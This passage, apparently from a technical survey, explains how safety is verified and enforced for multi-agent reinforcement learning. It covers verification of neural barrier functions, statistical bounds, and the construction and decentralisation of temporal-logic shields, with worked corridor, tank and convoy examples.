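**Formal verification** can check whole regions instead of samples. A verifier divides the state space into boxes and computes, layer by layer, bounds on the network's output across each box. Suppose a box in the corridor contains all states with $h$ between 1.0 and 1.1 metres, and the bounds show that the closing speed under the policies never exceeds 0.9 metres per second there. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition allows a closing speed of at least 1.0 metres per second, so it holds throughout the box. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the box and tries again. When every box passes, the candidate is a valid CBF for the model on the region the boxes cover.

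The barrier condition contains the gradient of $h$, so for a neural barrier the verifier must bound the network's derivatives as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses bounds that are linear functions of the state, which are tighter than constant bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using an established verifier of this kind for control problems. Exact methods exist for networks of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network is piecewise linear, and the verifier checks the pieces one by one.

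The number of cases grows in the same way for all these methods, although clever splitting delays the growth. They suit a single robot or a pair with a handful of state variables far better than a team. Verifying a team is also harder because the condition for one agent includes its neighbours' actions, which depend on neighbours further away.

A theorem in the DGPPO paper shows that, if agents influence each other only through their policies, a barrier verified for one team size also holds for every larger team. That size is the number of agents that fit into a circle whose radius is twice the sensing radius plus twice the farthest an agent can travel in one step. With the values in the paper's LiDAR tests, this is more than 900 agents, or more than 3,600 state variables. The theorem makes the problem finite, but it is still far too large to verify with a grid of boxes. Garg and colleagues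 list high dimensions and changing neighbourhoods among the main obstacles to verifying multi-agent systems.

Two recent papers try to make the verification problem smaller. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) concerns certificates for systems of interacting parts, covering both reaching a goal and avoiding danger. If the parts can be checked separately, the computation required depends on the largest part rather than the whole team. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves verification to run time. Checking only the states just ahead covers far less space than checking all states, but it may detect a fault when the agents have little time left to react, so they would still need a safe fallback.

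**Generalisation bounds** take the opposite approach and accept a small probability of failure. Qin and colleagues prove one for the case where training satisfies all conditions with margin $\gamma$ on $z_i$ independent sample trajectories for each agent $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance $\epsilon_i$ that a new trajectory violates the conditions then satisfies, for every agent,

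$$\epsilon_i \leq \mu_i\,\frac{\log^3 z_i}{\gamma^2}\,\mathcal{R}^2 + \mu_i\,\frac{\log\!\big(N\log(4b/\gamma)/\delta\big)}{z_i} ,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the networks are, $b$ bounds the size of the quantities in the conditions and $\mu_i$ is a constant. The number of agents $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, and the number of state variables doesn't appear directly at all, so the bound scales well.

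The bound can't be evaluated without values for $\mu_i$ and $\mathcal{R}$. It also limits the risk only for each agent individually. If that risk were one in a thousand, a team of 1,024 would still average about one agent per run that violates its conditions.

The larger problem is that the new trajectories must come from the same distribution as the samples, but changing the policy changes where the agents go. Qin and colleagues collect new data after each update until further updates change little. They argue that the remaining difference between the distributions is negligible by then, but leave the proof for later work. Their argument doesn't cover a team of 1,024 agents in a maze when training used eight agents in a different environment.

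**Statistical tests** need no assumptions about the network. If a policy completes $n$ independent runs without a collision, then with 95% confidence its true collision rate per run is below about $3/n$. The GCBF+ results average over 96 runs, so even if none had a collision, they would only show a rate below about 3%. Showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in a collision would take about 30,000 collision-free runs. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of agents or state variables, but a run with 1,024 agents counts as one test because the agents affect one another. The result also applies only to the tested policy under the tested conditions, and random starting positions may almost never produce the one arrangement that leads to a collision.

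Another approach combines sampling with a search over regions. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) builds on methods that identify safe regions of a network's input with a stated level of confidence. This kind of guarantee covers a region instead of a distribution of runs, but it has a small chance of being wrong.

### The case for measured safety

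The developers of these methods don't claim to have verified their networks. Qin and colleagues write that they can't guarantee 100% safety, because the conditions may fail at states outside the training data. The DGPPO paper says that learning to satisfy the conditions at all states is hard. Garg and colleagues, whose group developed GCBF and GCBF+, rate learned certificates as safe in theory but not in practice.

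The case for learned barriers is that the alternatives scale poorly. With more than 32 agents, the centralised QP in the GCBF+ comparison exceeded the available computing power. Qin and colleagues estimate that an existing hand-made barrier for drones, which simulates a backup manoeuvre at every step, would need more than 70 hours for one run with 32 drones, whereas their learned method takes about 200 seconds. For a swarm of hundreds, a policy that has rarely collided in large tests may be better than a formal guarantee that is infeasible to compute.

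This argument is strongest for machines with unknown or complicated dynamics, such as robots that push a load together. It is weaker for vehicles that can brake to a standstill along a known route, because the corner-budget filter of Xu and colleagues already has a proof for them that doesn't depend on the number of vehicles. Designers could still use a learned barrier to train the policy for a team of such vehicles, and use the proven filter for the final check of each action.

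## How a temporal-logic shield is computed

Before the agents start to learn, a program computes the temporal-logic shield from a rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) and a finite model of the agents' surroundings. It works out which actions to permit in each situation. Because the model is finite, the program can check every state, whereas training a neural barrier tests its condition only at sampled states.

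### Rules about sequences

An LTL formula describes a sequence of steps. At each step certain basic statements are true or false, such as $e_1$, "robot 1 enters the corridor", or $l_1$, "robot 1 leaves it". Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators for time:

- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
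- $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ (until): $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ (weak until): the same, except that $\psi$ may never hold, in which case $\varphi$ must hold for ever.

Collision avoidance is the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$. A stricter rule for the corridor is that once one robot has entered, the other must stay out until the first has left:

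$$\mathsf{G}\big(e_1 \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg e_2\ \mathsf{W}\ l_1)\big),$$

together with the same formula for robot 2 and a ban on entering at the same moment, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(e_1 \wedge e_2)$. This rule also prevents the standoff in which the robots meet face to face inside the corridor, which a barrier filter on their distance allows.

Shields usually enforce safety rules. A rule is a safety rule if every sequence that breaks it begins with a bad prefix, a finite series of steps after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) builds its safety fragment of LTL from basic statements and their negations, "and", "or", $\mathsf{X}$ and $\mathsf{W}$, and defines "always" as $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{false}$.

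The fragment leaves out $\mathsf{F}$ and $\mathsf{U}$. If the corridor rule used $\mathsf{U}$, it would also require robot 1 to leave at some point. A robot that stayed inside forever would break the rule, but an observer could not tell at any step, since the robot might still leave. Such requirements are called liveness properties. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that they are harder to enforce because whenever a shield steps in, it may be too early, as the agent might have met the requirement by itself later. A deadline removes this problem by turning the requirement into a safety rule, such as "Robot 1 leaves within 30 steps".

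### From the rule to an automaton

A program translates the safety rule into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the sequence step by step. The automaton for the corridor rule has four states: "free", "robot 1 inside", "robot 2 inside" and "violated". If robot 2 enters while the automaton is in "robot 1 inside" and robot 1 is not leaving at that moment, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

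The automaton's state serves as memory. If the shield receives only signals from the doors, the current signal doesn't show whether the corridor is occupied, but the automaton's state does. The learning agents need this information too. Otherwise, the shield would let a robot enter at one moment and stop it at another, although the robot observed the same thing both times. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, therefore assumes that the learner observes the shield's state as well as the environment's.

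The running example is a hot-water tank whose controller opens and closes the inflow valve. After every switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. The tank must also never run dry or overflow.

### A finite model of the environment

To plan ahead, the shield needs a model of how the environment can respond to an action. This model, called the abstraction, is a second finite automaton. An observer function $f$ maps each real state to a label that keeps only what matters for safety, and the abstraction describes which sequences of labels and actions are possible. It must include every sequence that can occur, and may include others.

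In the abstraction for the tank, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which depends on the water level in an unknown way and which the agent has to learn to minimise. In a multi-agent example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, low-resolution satellite images may be good enough for computing a shield for a team of rescue robots, but not for planning their routes.

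### Solving the safety game

The program combines the two automata into a product and treats it as a safety game. Each state of the product records both how far the rule has progressed and what the environment is doing. The agents choose a joint action, and the environment then chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. The environment wins if the game ever reaches a state that violates the rule.

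The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the agents can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. Let $F$ be the set of states in which the rule is still intact, and let $\mathrm{Post}(g,a)$ be the set of possible next states after action $a$ in state $g$. The program starts with $F$ and repeatedly removes states:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \big\{\, g \in W_k \;:\; \mathrm{Post}(g,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\big\}.$$

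A state drops out if, for every action, the environment has a reply that leads outside the current set. The sets only shrink and the game is finite, so at some point a round removes nothing, and the remaining set is $W$. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the whole computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph. The shield then permits the actions

$$A_W(g) = \{\, a : \mathrm{Post}(g,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

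Suppose the level in the water tank is always a whole number of litres and must not fall below 1. In some states, the valve is closed and has to stay closed for $m$ more seconds. The first round removes those with 1 litre left and $m \geq 1$, because that litre may drain before the valve can open. The second round removes those with 2 litres left and $m \geq 2$, because a litre may drain and lead to a state that the first round removed.

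Suppose the controller tries to close the valve at 3 litres. After one second the tank may hold 2 litres with two seconds left before the valve may reopen. That state is outside $W$, so the shield forbids closing. Closing at 4 litres is safe. Similarly, the valve must not open above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close again and the upper limit is 99. Alshiekh and colleagues report these limits for their shield, which they obtained from a game with 602 states. The rounds of removal serve the same purpose as the stopping distance in a barrier function, but the designer does not have to find a formula.

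### Minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to interfere minimally as well as keep the agent safe, since a shield that allowed only standing still would keep many robots safe. Minimal interference means that the shield may block an action only if the action could endanger safety. They prove this relative to the abstraction. For every blocked action, some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far would give the action a positive probability of leading to a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous than that one, so a cruder abstraction leads to more interference.

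With several agents, a shield can often correct an unsafe joint action in more than one way. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore require the shield to change the actions of as few agents as possible, which they count as a second part of minimal interference.

### Two robots in a row of cells

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate their centralised shield, a single shield that corrects the joint action of the whole team, on the six-cell corridor. Their abstraction tracks only the difference between the robots' positions, $d = p_1 - p_2$. When robot 1 is in the cell directly to the left of robot 2, $d$ is −1. The rule for this side is

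$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\Big( d = 0 \ \vee\ \big(d = -1 \wedge a \in \{(\text{stay},\text{left}),\ (\text{right},\text{left}),\ (\text{right},\text{stay})\}\big)\Big),$$

and a mirrored part covers $d = 1$. The rule has to name the forbidden moves, because two robots that swap places take $d$ from −1 to 1 without ever making it 0.

Suppose the robots are in neighbouring cells, and robot 1 proposes to stay while robot 2 proposes to move left. In the product game, (stay, left) leads to an unsafe state. The shield replaces it with (stay, stay) and gives robot 2 a penalty of 1 for the rejected proposal. Since the robots can always stay, every state without a collision belongs to the winning region, and the iteration ends after one round. Robots that took several cells to stop would need more rounds, as in the tank example.

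The choice of abstraction matters even in this small example. Suppose the neighbouring robots are about to move towards each other, (right, left). Stopping both changes two actions, while sending robot 1 back, (left, left), changes only one and keeps the robots a cell apart. But if robot 1 is already in cell 1, the wall holds it there and robot 2 hits it. An abstraction that tracks only $d$ can't distinguish the two cases. The shield may therefore cause a collision if its designer ignores the wall, and accounting for the wall means rejecting (left, left) everywhere, even in the middle of the corridor. Recording the positions as well would solve this but make the game larger.

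### The correctness theorem and its assumptions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run of the shielded system violates the rule, during learning or afterwards, whatever actions the policy outputs. The shield also always permits at least one action. The proof uses the same induction as for any filter that permits only verified actions. Here, the verified actions are those that keep the game in $W$. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use the same argument for a team of agents.

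The theorem requires the game to start in the winning region and the abstraction to cover everything the real environment can do. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues counts this as a win for the shield, because the shield is responsible only for environments that fit the abstraction. The product game then moves to what they call a paradise state, where no action can make the shield lose, so it stops blocking actions. A designer who wants protection in that situation has to detect it and provide a fallback.

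The labels must also be right. As Koenighofer and colleagues point out, a shield can keep the system out of any state labelled "collision", but it can't make sure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

### Experiments with one agent and with two

Alshiekh and colleagues tested single-agent shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The program computed each shield for the grids, the car and the tank in at most two seconds. The rule in one grid needed memory because the robot could cross a bomb but not stay on it for more than two steps in a row. In Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out.

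The shielded agents never violated their rules. They learned about as well as unshielded agents in Seaquest and faster in most of the other tests. Some of the extra speed may come from additional learning updates rather than from safety. In the grids, the agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The agent then updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the executed one, making up to four updates per step.

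Penalties for rejected actions did not always help. In the grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. With or without a penalty, the agent may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ran the centralised shield with CQ-learning on four grid maps, each with two agents. The table compares evaluation results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten independent repetitions.

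| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps, no shield / shield | Reward, no shield / shield | Collisions, no shield / shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 / 7.0 | 89.5 / 93.9 | 0.4 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 / 12.1 | 89.0 / 88.4 | 0.2 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 / 28.4 | 30.4 / 73.9 | 0.9 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 / 12.0 | 84.8 / 88.4 | 0.3 / 0 |

The zero collision counts follow from the theorem, since the shield was active during evaluation. The shielded agents were faster and earned more reward on three maps, and were only slightly slower on the Pentagon map. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. Part of the large gain on the MIT map probably reflects how badly CQ-learning alone did there, since independent Q-learning without a shield took only 20.8 steps and had no collisions in evaluation.

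All shields took less than two minutes to compute. The computation failed for more than two agents on these maps, so the tests with four agents used several smaller shields, each covering part of the grid.

### When the environment is random

The safety game has no probabilities, so the shield rejects a move if a gust of wind could then push the drone into a building, even if such gusts are extremely rare. Where some risk is unavoidable, the winning region may be empty, and then no shield exists.

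Probabilistic shields, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) developed for Markov decision processes, accept a small risk. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from $s$, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible. It is 1 for unsafe states. For all others $x_0(s) = 0$, and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

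The shield permits action $a$ if the sum for that action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The limit of $h$ steps is necessary because even a tiny risk, repeated for ever, almost certainly leads to a violation. If no action meets the threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits those that are nearly as safe as the safest one. When transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range, it assumes the worst values in that range. Existing software for such calculations includes the Python tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on Storm, an established program for checking probabilistic models.

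Koenighofer and colleagues tested three values of the threshold $\varepsilon$ on a simulated delivery drone, in wind that had a 5% chance of displacing it at each step. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the drone flew all the way round a building. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ or $0.05$, it learned to fly between the buildings at a slightly larger distance. It also learned faster and collected more reward than with $\varepsilon = 0$ or without a shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations.

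The threshold applies to each decision separately, not to the whole run. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a 5% risk of a collision and can always wait instead. A shield with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ permits the shortcut every time, because the robot could wait from then on. After 20 shortcuts, the probability of at least one collision is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the total probability of a violation, there is an environment in which no shield can both respect the limit and leave every safe policy alone. For example, a coin toss might send a robot into one of two rooms, each offering an action that always ends in a crash. If the limit is 50%, a policy that crashes in either room alone is acceptable, but one that crashes in both is not. The shield's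 decision can depend on the room the robot is in, but not on what the policy would have done in the other. If the shield permits the crash in both rooms, it lets the unsafe policy exceed the limit, and if it forbids the crash in either, it interferes with an acceptable policy. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which is why the ordinary shield can be both safe and minimally interfering.

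A designer must then choose which property to give up. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it has not observed. It always respects the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as an ordinary shield with no tolerance for risk. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and never interferes with a safe policy, but it can permit policies that exceed the limit. A third kind starts as the ordinary shield and, after each episode, adds those of the agent's choices that keep the worst permitted policy within the limit. It stays safe and becomes more permissive over time, though this may require a long record of past choices. The shield must not change during an episode, because that can let unsafe policies pass.

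### Continuous systems

Robots move through continuous space, which has infinitely many states. In general, no algorithm can compute a safety strategy for such a system directly, as *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) notes. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and play the safety game on the cells. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues let the game move from one cell to another under an action if at least one state in the first cell can reach the second under that action. The program then finds the winning region by the same iteration as before, and the shield permits the same actions everywhere within a cell. A shield for the cells is also a shield for the continuous system, by a theorem stated in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025).

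Dividing the state space into cells makes the shield somewhat more cautious than necessary. Suppose two corridor robots choose velocities of −1, 0 or 1 metre per second every 0.1 seconds, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.2 metres per step when both approach at full speed. Let $h$ again be the gap beyond the minimum separation. With cells 0.1 metres wide, the shield permits full speed from $h = 0.2$ metres, which is the true limit. With cells 0.5 metres wide, it forbids any approach below $h = 0.5$ metres, because it treats all states in a cell alike and the lowest cell includes states at the boundary. Smaller cells reduce this excess caution, but more of them are needed.

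The theorem also needs the correct list of moves between cells. For systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, computing this list exactly is undecidable. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate each action from several starting points in every cell and record where the system ends up. They don't claim a strict guarantee, since the samples may miss a dangerous transition, but their shielded controllers were safe in statistical tests. One of these controllers had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments. Without a shield, the learned strategy sometimes let the ball stop bouncing, even though the penalty for this was 1,000, compared with 1 per hit. Controllers trained with the shield also did better than those that received it only after training.

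Another approach avoids the grid by extending LTL with statements about real numbers, such as "the distance is below 0.5". Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used shields of this type for a simulated robot that moves through a continuous space. They picked the five best of more than 250 trained policies. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs that would make each of them act unsafely. The shield eliminated the collisions that occurred in longer use. It changed at most 11% of the actions, but had a run-time overhead of 31 to 40 times. Corsi and colleagues reduce this overhead by first verifying in which regions the policy is safe by itself, then running the shield only in the others.

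## How a shield is divided among agents

The computation needed to build a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the shield must communicate instantly with every agent. Using several shields, each covering part of the map, reduces the computation. Dividing the permitted actions among the agents removes the need for communication.

### A shield for each region

Factored shielding divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield. In the six-cell corridor, shield A could cover cells 1 to 3 and shield B cells 4 to 6. Each shield corrects the agents currently in its region. The size of its safety game depends on the region and on how many agents may be there at once, but not on the total number of agents.

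A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides accept the move. Suppose robot 2 is in cell 4 and proposes to move left into cell 3. The algorithm turns this move into two requests, one to leave shield B and one to join shield A. If robot 1 is in cell 3 and proposes to stay there, shield A rejects the request to join. The algorithm then replaces robot 2's move with a default safe action, here staying in cell 4. Because robot 2's move can be rejected, shield B keeps any third robot out of cell 4 until robot 2 has left.

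The original guarantee still holds after the shield is divided, because every shield allows for a rejected request. This requires a default action that is safe at every border. A robot that can stop within one step has such an action, but one that needs several cells to stop would have to slow down before reaching the border.

The same precaution makes agents wait. Suppose two robots are driving right, one in cell 2 and the other ahead of it in cell 3. They could safely move together, but shield A has no information about whether shield B will admit the front robot, so it holds the rear one back.

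ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested regions of three by three cells on their four maps, with two agents and CQ-learning. The agents again had no collisions in evaluation, and they took 0.3 to 2.1 steps longer than with the centralised shield. The reward was about the same on one map and 4 to 5 points lower on two others. On the MIT map it fell from 73.9 to 38.0, and the 1.6 extra steps account for less than two points of that drop. Wall hits may account for much of the rest, because an agent loses 10 points for each one and the rule against collisions between agents doesn't prevent them.

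In the four-agent tests with MADDPG, which also used factored shields, shielded and unshielded agents earned similar rewards in one task. In the other, the unshielded agents earned more but collided thousands of times. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the regions by hand, using what they knew about each task. The saving in computation disappears if many agents can gather in one region, because its shield must then handle all of them.

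### Shields that merge and split

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the waiting at borders by making the shields move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next $k$ steps. At every step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together and merges their shields into one that monitors all their states and actions. When the agents move apart, the shield splits again. The two robots driving in convoy would share one shield, which can verify that moving together is safe.

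The program computes these shields while the agents are running, so it can't explore the whole state space and instead solves a safety game that lasts only $k$ steps. If all the agents gather in one place, the method still produces one centralised shield, but that shield covers only the next $k$ steps.

Xiao and colleagues prove that every step is safe. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that looking $k$ steps ahead does not keep the agents safe forever. A small example supports the objection. Suppose a robot is moving at 3 cells per step towards a parked one and can reduce its speed by at most 1 at each step. With full braking it moves 2 more cells and then 1, so it needs 3 free cells to stop. If exactly 3 are free, a shield that looks one step ahead lets the robot keep its speed, because the robot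 ends that step just short of the parked one. On the next step the robot must move at least 2 cells, so no action is safe.

A larger $k$ helps only soon after the shield is computed. If a shield is used for all its $k$ steps, it checks only one step ahead at the last one. Recomputing the shield at every step, with a $k$ that covers the stopping time, would fix the problem in this example but would take more computation.

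In grid worlds with four agents, neither kind of shield allowed a collision, and agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps than agents with factored ones. Xiao and colleagues also compared dynamic shields with a barrier filter based on the barrier functions of Cai and colleagues. The agents had momentum and could brake, and the model of their motion was known. Neither method had a collision with 4, 8 or 12 agents. In a task where agents spread out to reach targets, the mean reward with four agents was −77 for the shield and −75 for the barrier filter. With twelve agents, it was −129 for the shield and −138 for the filter. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the shield interferes less in larger teams, but the twelve-agent results varied by about 10 points between test runs, so the difference is only suggestive.

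Xiao and colleagues then removed the braking action and replaced the known model with a neural network trained on 300,000 samples of experience, which the agents gathered by acting at random before any shield existed. With eight agents, the per-time-step safety rate stayed above 90%, higher than for agents trained with a safety penalty. However, the shield no longer guarantees safety, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model can accumulate over the steps and weaken it.

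### One set of permitted actions per agent

Factored and dynamic shields still need messages at run time. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) remove the need for these messages in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm takes a finished centralised shield and gives each agent its own list of permitted actions for every situation. Every combination of actions from these lists must be safe, since no agent knows what the others will choose. Melcer and colleagues call a shield with this property Cartesian.

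This requirement can rule out safe behaviour. Put robot 1 in cell 2 of the corridor and robot 2 in cell 4, with one free cell between them:

| | Robot 2 stays | Robot 2 advances |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 stays | Safe | Safe |
| Robot 1 advances | Safe | Collision in cell 3 |

Suppose two robots can each stay or advance, and the only unsafe combination is both advancing at once. A centralised shield permits all three safe combinations. If each robot instead has its own list of permitted actions, the lists can allow at most two of the three, because "advance" can't safely appear on both. For example, if robot 1 may stay or advance and robot 2 must stay, the team loses the safe combination in which robot 2 advances alone.

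The algorithm starts from any safe combination of actions and tries to add one action at a time. Suppose it starts with both robots staying. Adding "advance" to robot 1's list creates one new combination, which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it. Adding "advance" to robot 2's list would then create two more, including the one in which both robots advance and collide, so the algorithm rejects it. Robot 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way, only because the algorithm tried its action first. Robot 2 can't advance even when robot 1 stays. Fixed responsibility shares for barriers cause a similar loss, because they reserve part of an allowance for a robot that may not use it.

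The second requirement is that the agents agree on the shield's internal state. Each agent keeps its own copy of that state and has to update it without knowing what its teammates did. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, each agent controls a valve, and water flows through an open valve only some of the time. An agent that sees no flow at a teammate's valve can't tell whether the valve is closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether it is closed, the agents' copies could end up different. So the algorithm also rejects any action that would leave the next state ambiguous.

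Melcer and colleagues prove that the agents' separate lists of permitted actions enforce every rule the centralised shield enforced, provided all actions are physically available in every state. Each agent always has at least one permitted action. If the centralised shield was Cartesian and unambiguous, the lists could not permit any more behaviour without losing safety.

On four grid maps with two agents, the centralised shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per state, and the separate lists permitted 22.07. Melcer and colleagues describe the separate lists as not much more restrictive, though the average number of forbidden joint actions rose from 1.70 to 2.93. Most of the new restrictions apply where agents are close to each other.

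After 2.5 million training steps, the agents performed about equally well with either shield in most settings. On the Pentagon map with random starting positions, agents earned 80.3 points with the separate lists and 88.4 with the other shield, a difference of more than twice the standard error. Neither shield allowed a violation.

A second test gave the agents momentum but let them observe only their relative positions. The shields could compute velocity from successive positions because their internal state serves as memory. With random starts, unshielded agents committed about 116 violations in 100 test episodes, and shielded agents committed none. Agents with separate lists even earned more reward than agents with the centralised shield, 80.5 against 70.8.

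The method doesn't reduce the computation needed to build the centralised shield. Before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable states, that shield had 71,130 states for two agents on a grid, and 170,348 with momentum added. Computing the grid shield took about five minutes, and dividing it took under 30 seconds. They also report that several early versions of their environment models contained subtle but serious bugs. Dividing a shield passes any such error on to every agent.

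### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a shield for each agent from a small model that contains only the variables the agent observes, without ever computing a centralised shield. In their main example, a column of cars follows a leader that the agents don't control. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and must keep that distance above 0 and below 200 metres.

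Most of these shields can't be computed separately. A car can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and after a collision it stands still and can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. The small model must include this possibility, so no strategy in it is safe in every case. Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by computing each car's shield under the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind ensures.

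Such guarantees can fail if they depend on each other. In the two-by-two example, suppose each robot's shield lets it advance on the assumption that the other robot stays out of cell 3. Each shield is correct if its assumption holds, but both robots may advance and collide.

Brorholt and colleagues exclude such circles by numbering the agents. Agent $i$ must keep its promise $\varphi_i$, and may rely only on the promises of agents with lower numbers:

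$$\text{assuming } \varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_{i-1}, \quad \text{the shield of agent } i \text{ ensures } \varphi_i .$$

Agent 1's promise doesn't depend on any other agent, so it holds unconditionally. This makes agent 2's assumption true, so its promise also holds, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent in turn. In the column of cars, numbering starts from the back because the last car has no car behind it. If the promises together imply the rule for the whole team, the original guarantee still holds. Each agent needs only its own observations and sends no messages.

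Computing a separate shield for each car is much faster than computing one centralised shield. With three cars, two of them controlled, computing a centralised shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the maximum distance was lowered from 200 to 50 metres, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. Since all cars follow the same rule, Brorholt and colleagues reused that shield for all nine controlled cars in a column of ten.

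The second example is a chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit has a storage tank that must not overflow, and the two units that supply consumers must not run dry. One of these two can't guarantee this by itself, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumers take. Every unit must therefore also guarantee that it won't run dry. The first three can do so independently, and the later ones rely on the units that feed them. Each agent observes only a clock and the level in its own tank, and the shields took less than a second to compute.

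The order can also simplify learning. In both examples, the shields leave each agent dependent on teammates in only one direction, so Brorholt and colleagues train the agents one after another, in the reverse of the order of promises. The front controlled car learns first because each car depends on how the car ahead drives. In the plant, agents trained this way reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

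In the column of ten cars, the lowest cost with this method was 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy, which kept the cars very close together, risking a crash. Each shielded agent also minimises only its own cost, so the result may not be the best for the team.

Someone still has to find suitable promises, and Brorholt and colleagues call this an art. Some tasks also have no suitable order of the agents, because two of them each need a promise from the other.

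### Promises in both directions

Adalat and colleagues allow mutual promises by checking them all at once. A contract in their method consists of one safety formula per agent, and the formulas together must imply the rule for the whole team. A program combines the automata for all the formulas with a finite model of the environment and removes states in rounds, as in an ordinary safety game:

$$W_{k+1} = \big\{\, x \in W_k :\ \text{there are non-empty lists } R^1,\dots,R^n \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for all } a \in R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \,\big\}.$$

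Here $R^i$ is a list of permitted actions for agent $i$, and $W_0$ contains the states in which no agent has broken its promise. A state remains in the set after a round if the agents are sure to stay in the set whatever actions they choose from their lists. If the starting state remains after every round, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its list.

The circularity is harmless here because the program has checked every combination of actions that the lists allow, so no guarantee depends on an unproven one. In the two-by-two example, the earlier circular pair of shields would fail this check because their lists allow the collision.

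A list may contain a single action, so any joint action that a centralised shield could use can also be written as one single-action list per agent. Requiring separate lists therefore removes no states from the winning region for a given contract. It only limits how many actions the agents can choose from in each state.

The contract determines which safe combinations remain. A contract that requires robot 2 to stay lets robot 1 advance, and vice versa. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm makes this choice arbitrarily, whereas Adalat and colleagues choose by reward. They certify a library of contracts before training and treat the choice among them as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries several options and gradually favours those with the highest rewards. The agents train under one contract for five or ten episodes at a time. The bandit algorithm then compares recent team rewards, usually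 with a bonus for contracts it has seldom tried. A stricter contract can yield the highest reward because it may fix which robot goes first when the learners can't coordinate this themselves.

Contracts can be changed safely only between episodes, because in the middle of an episode the team might be in a state from which the new contract can't keep it safe.

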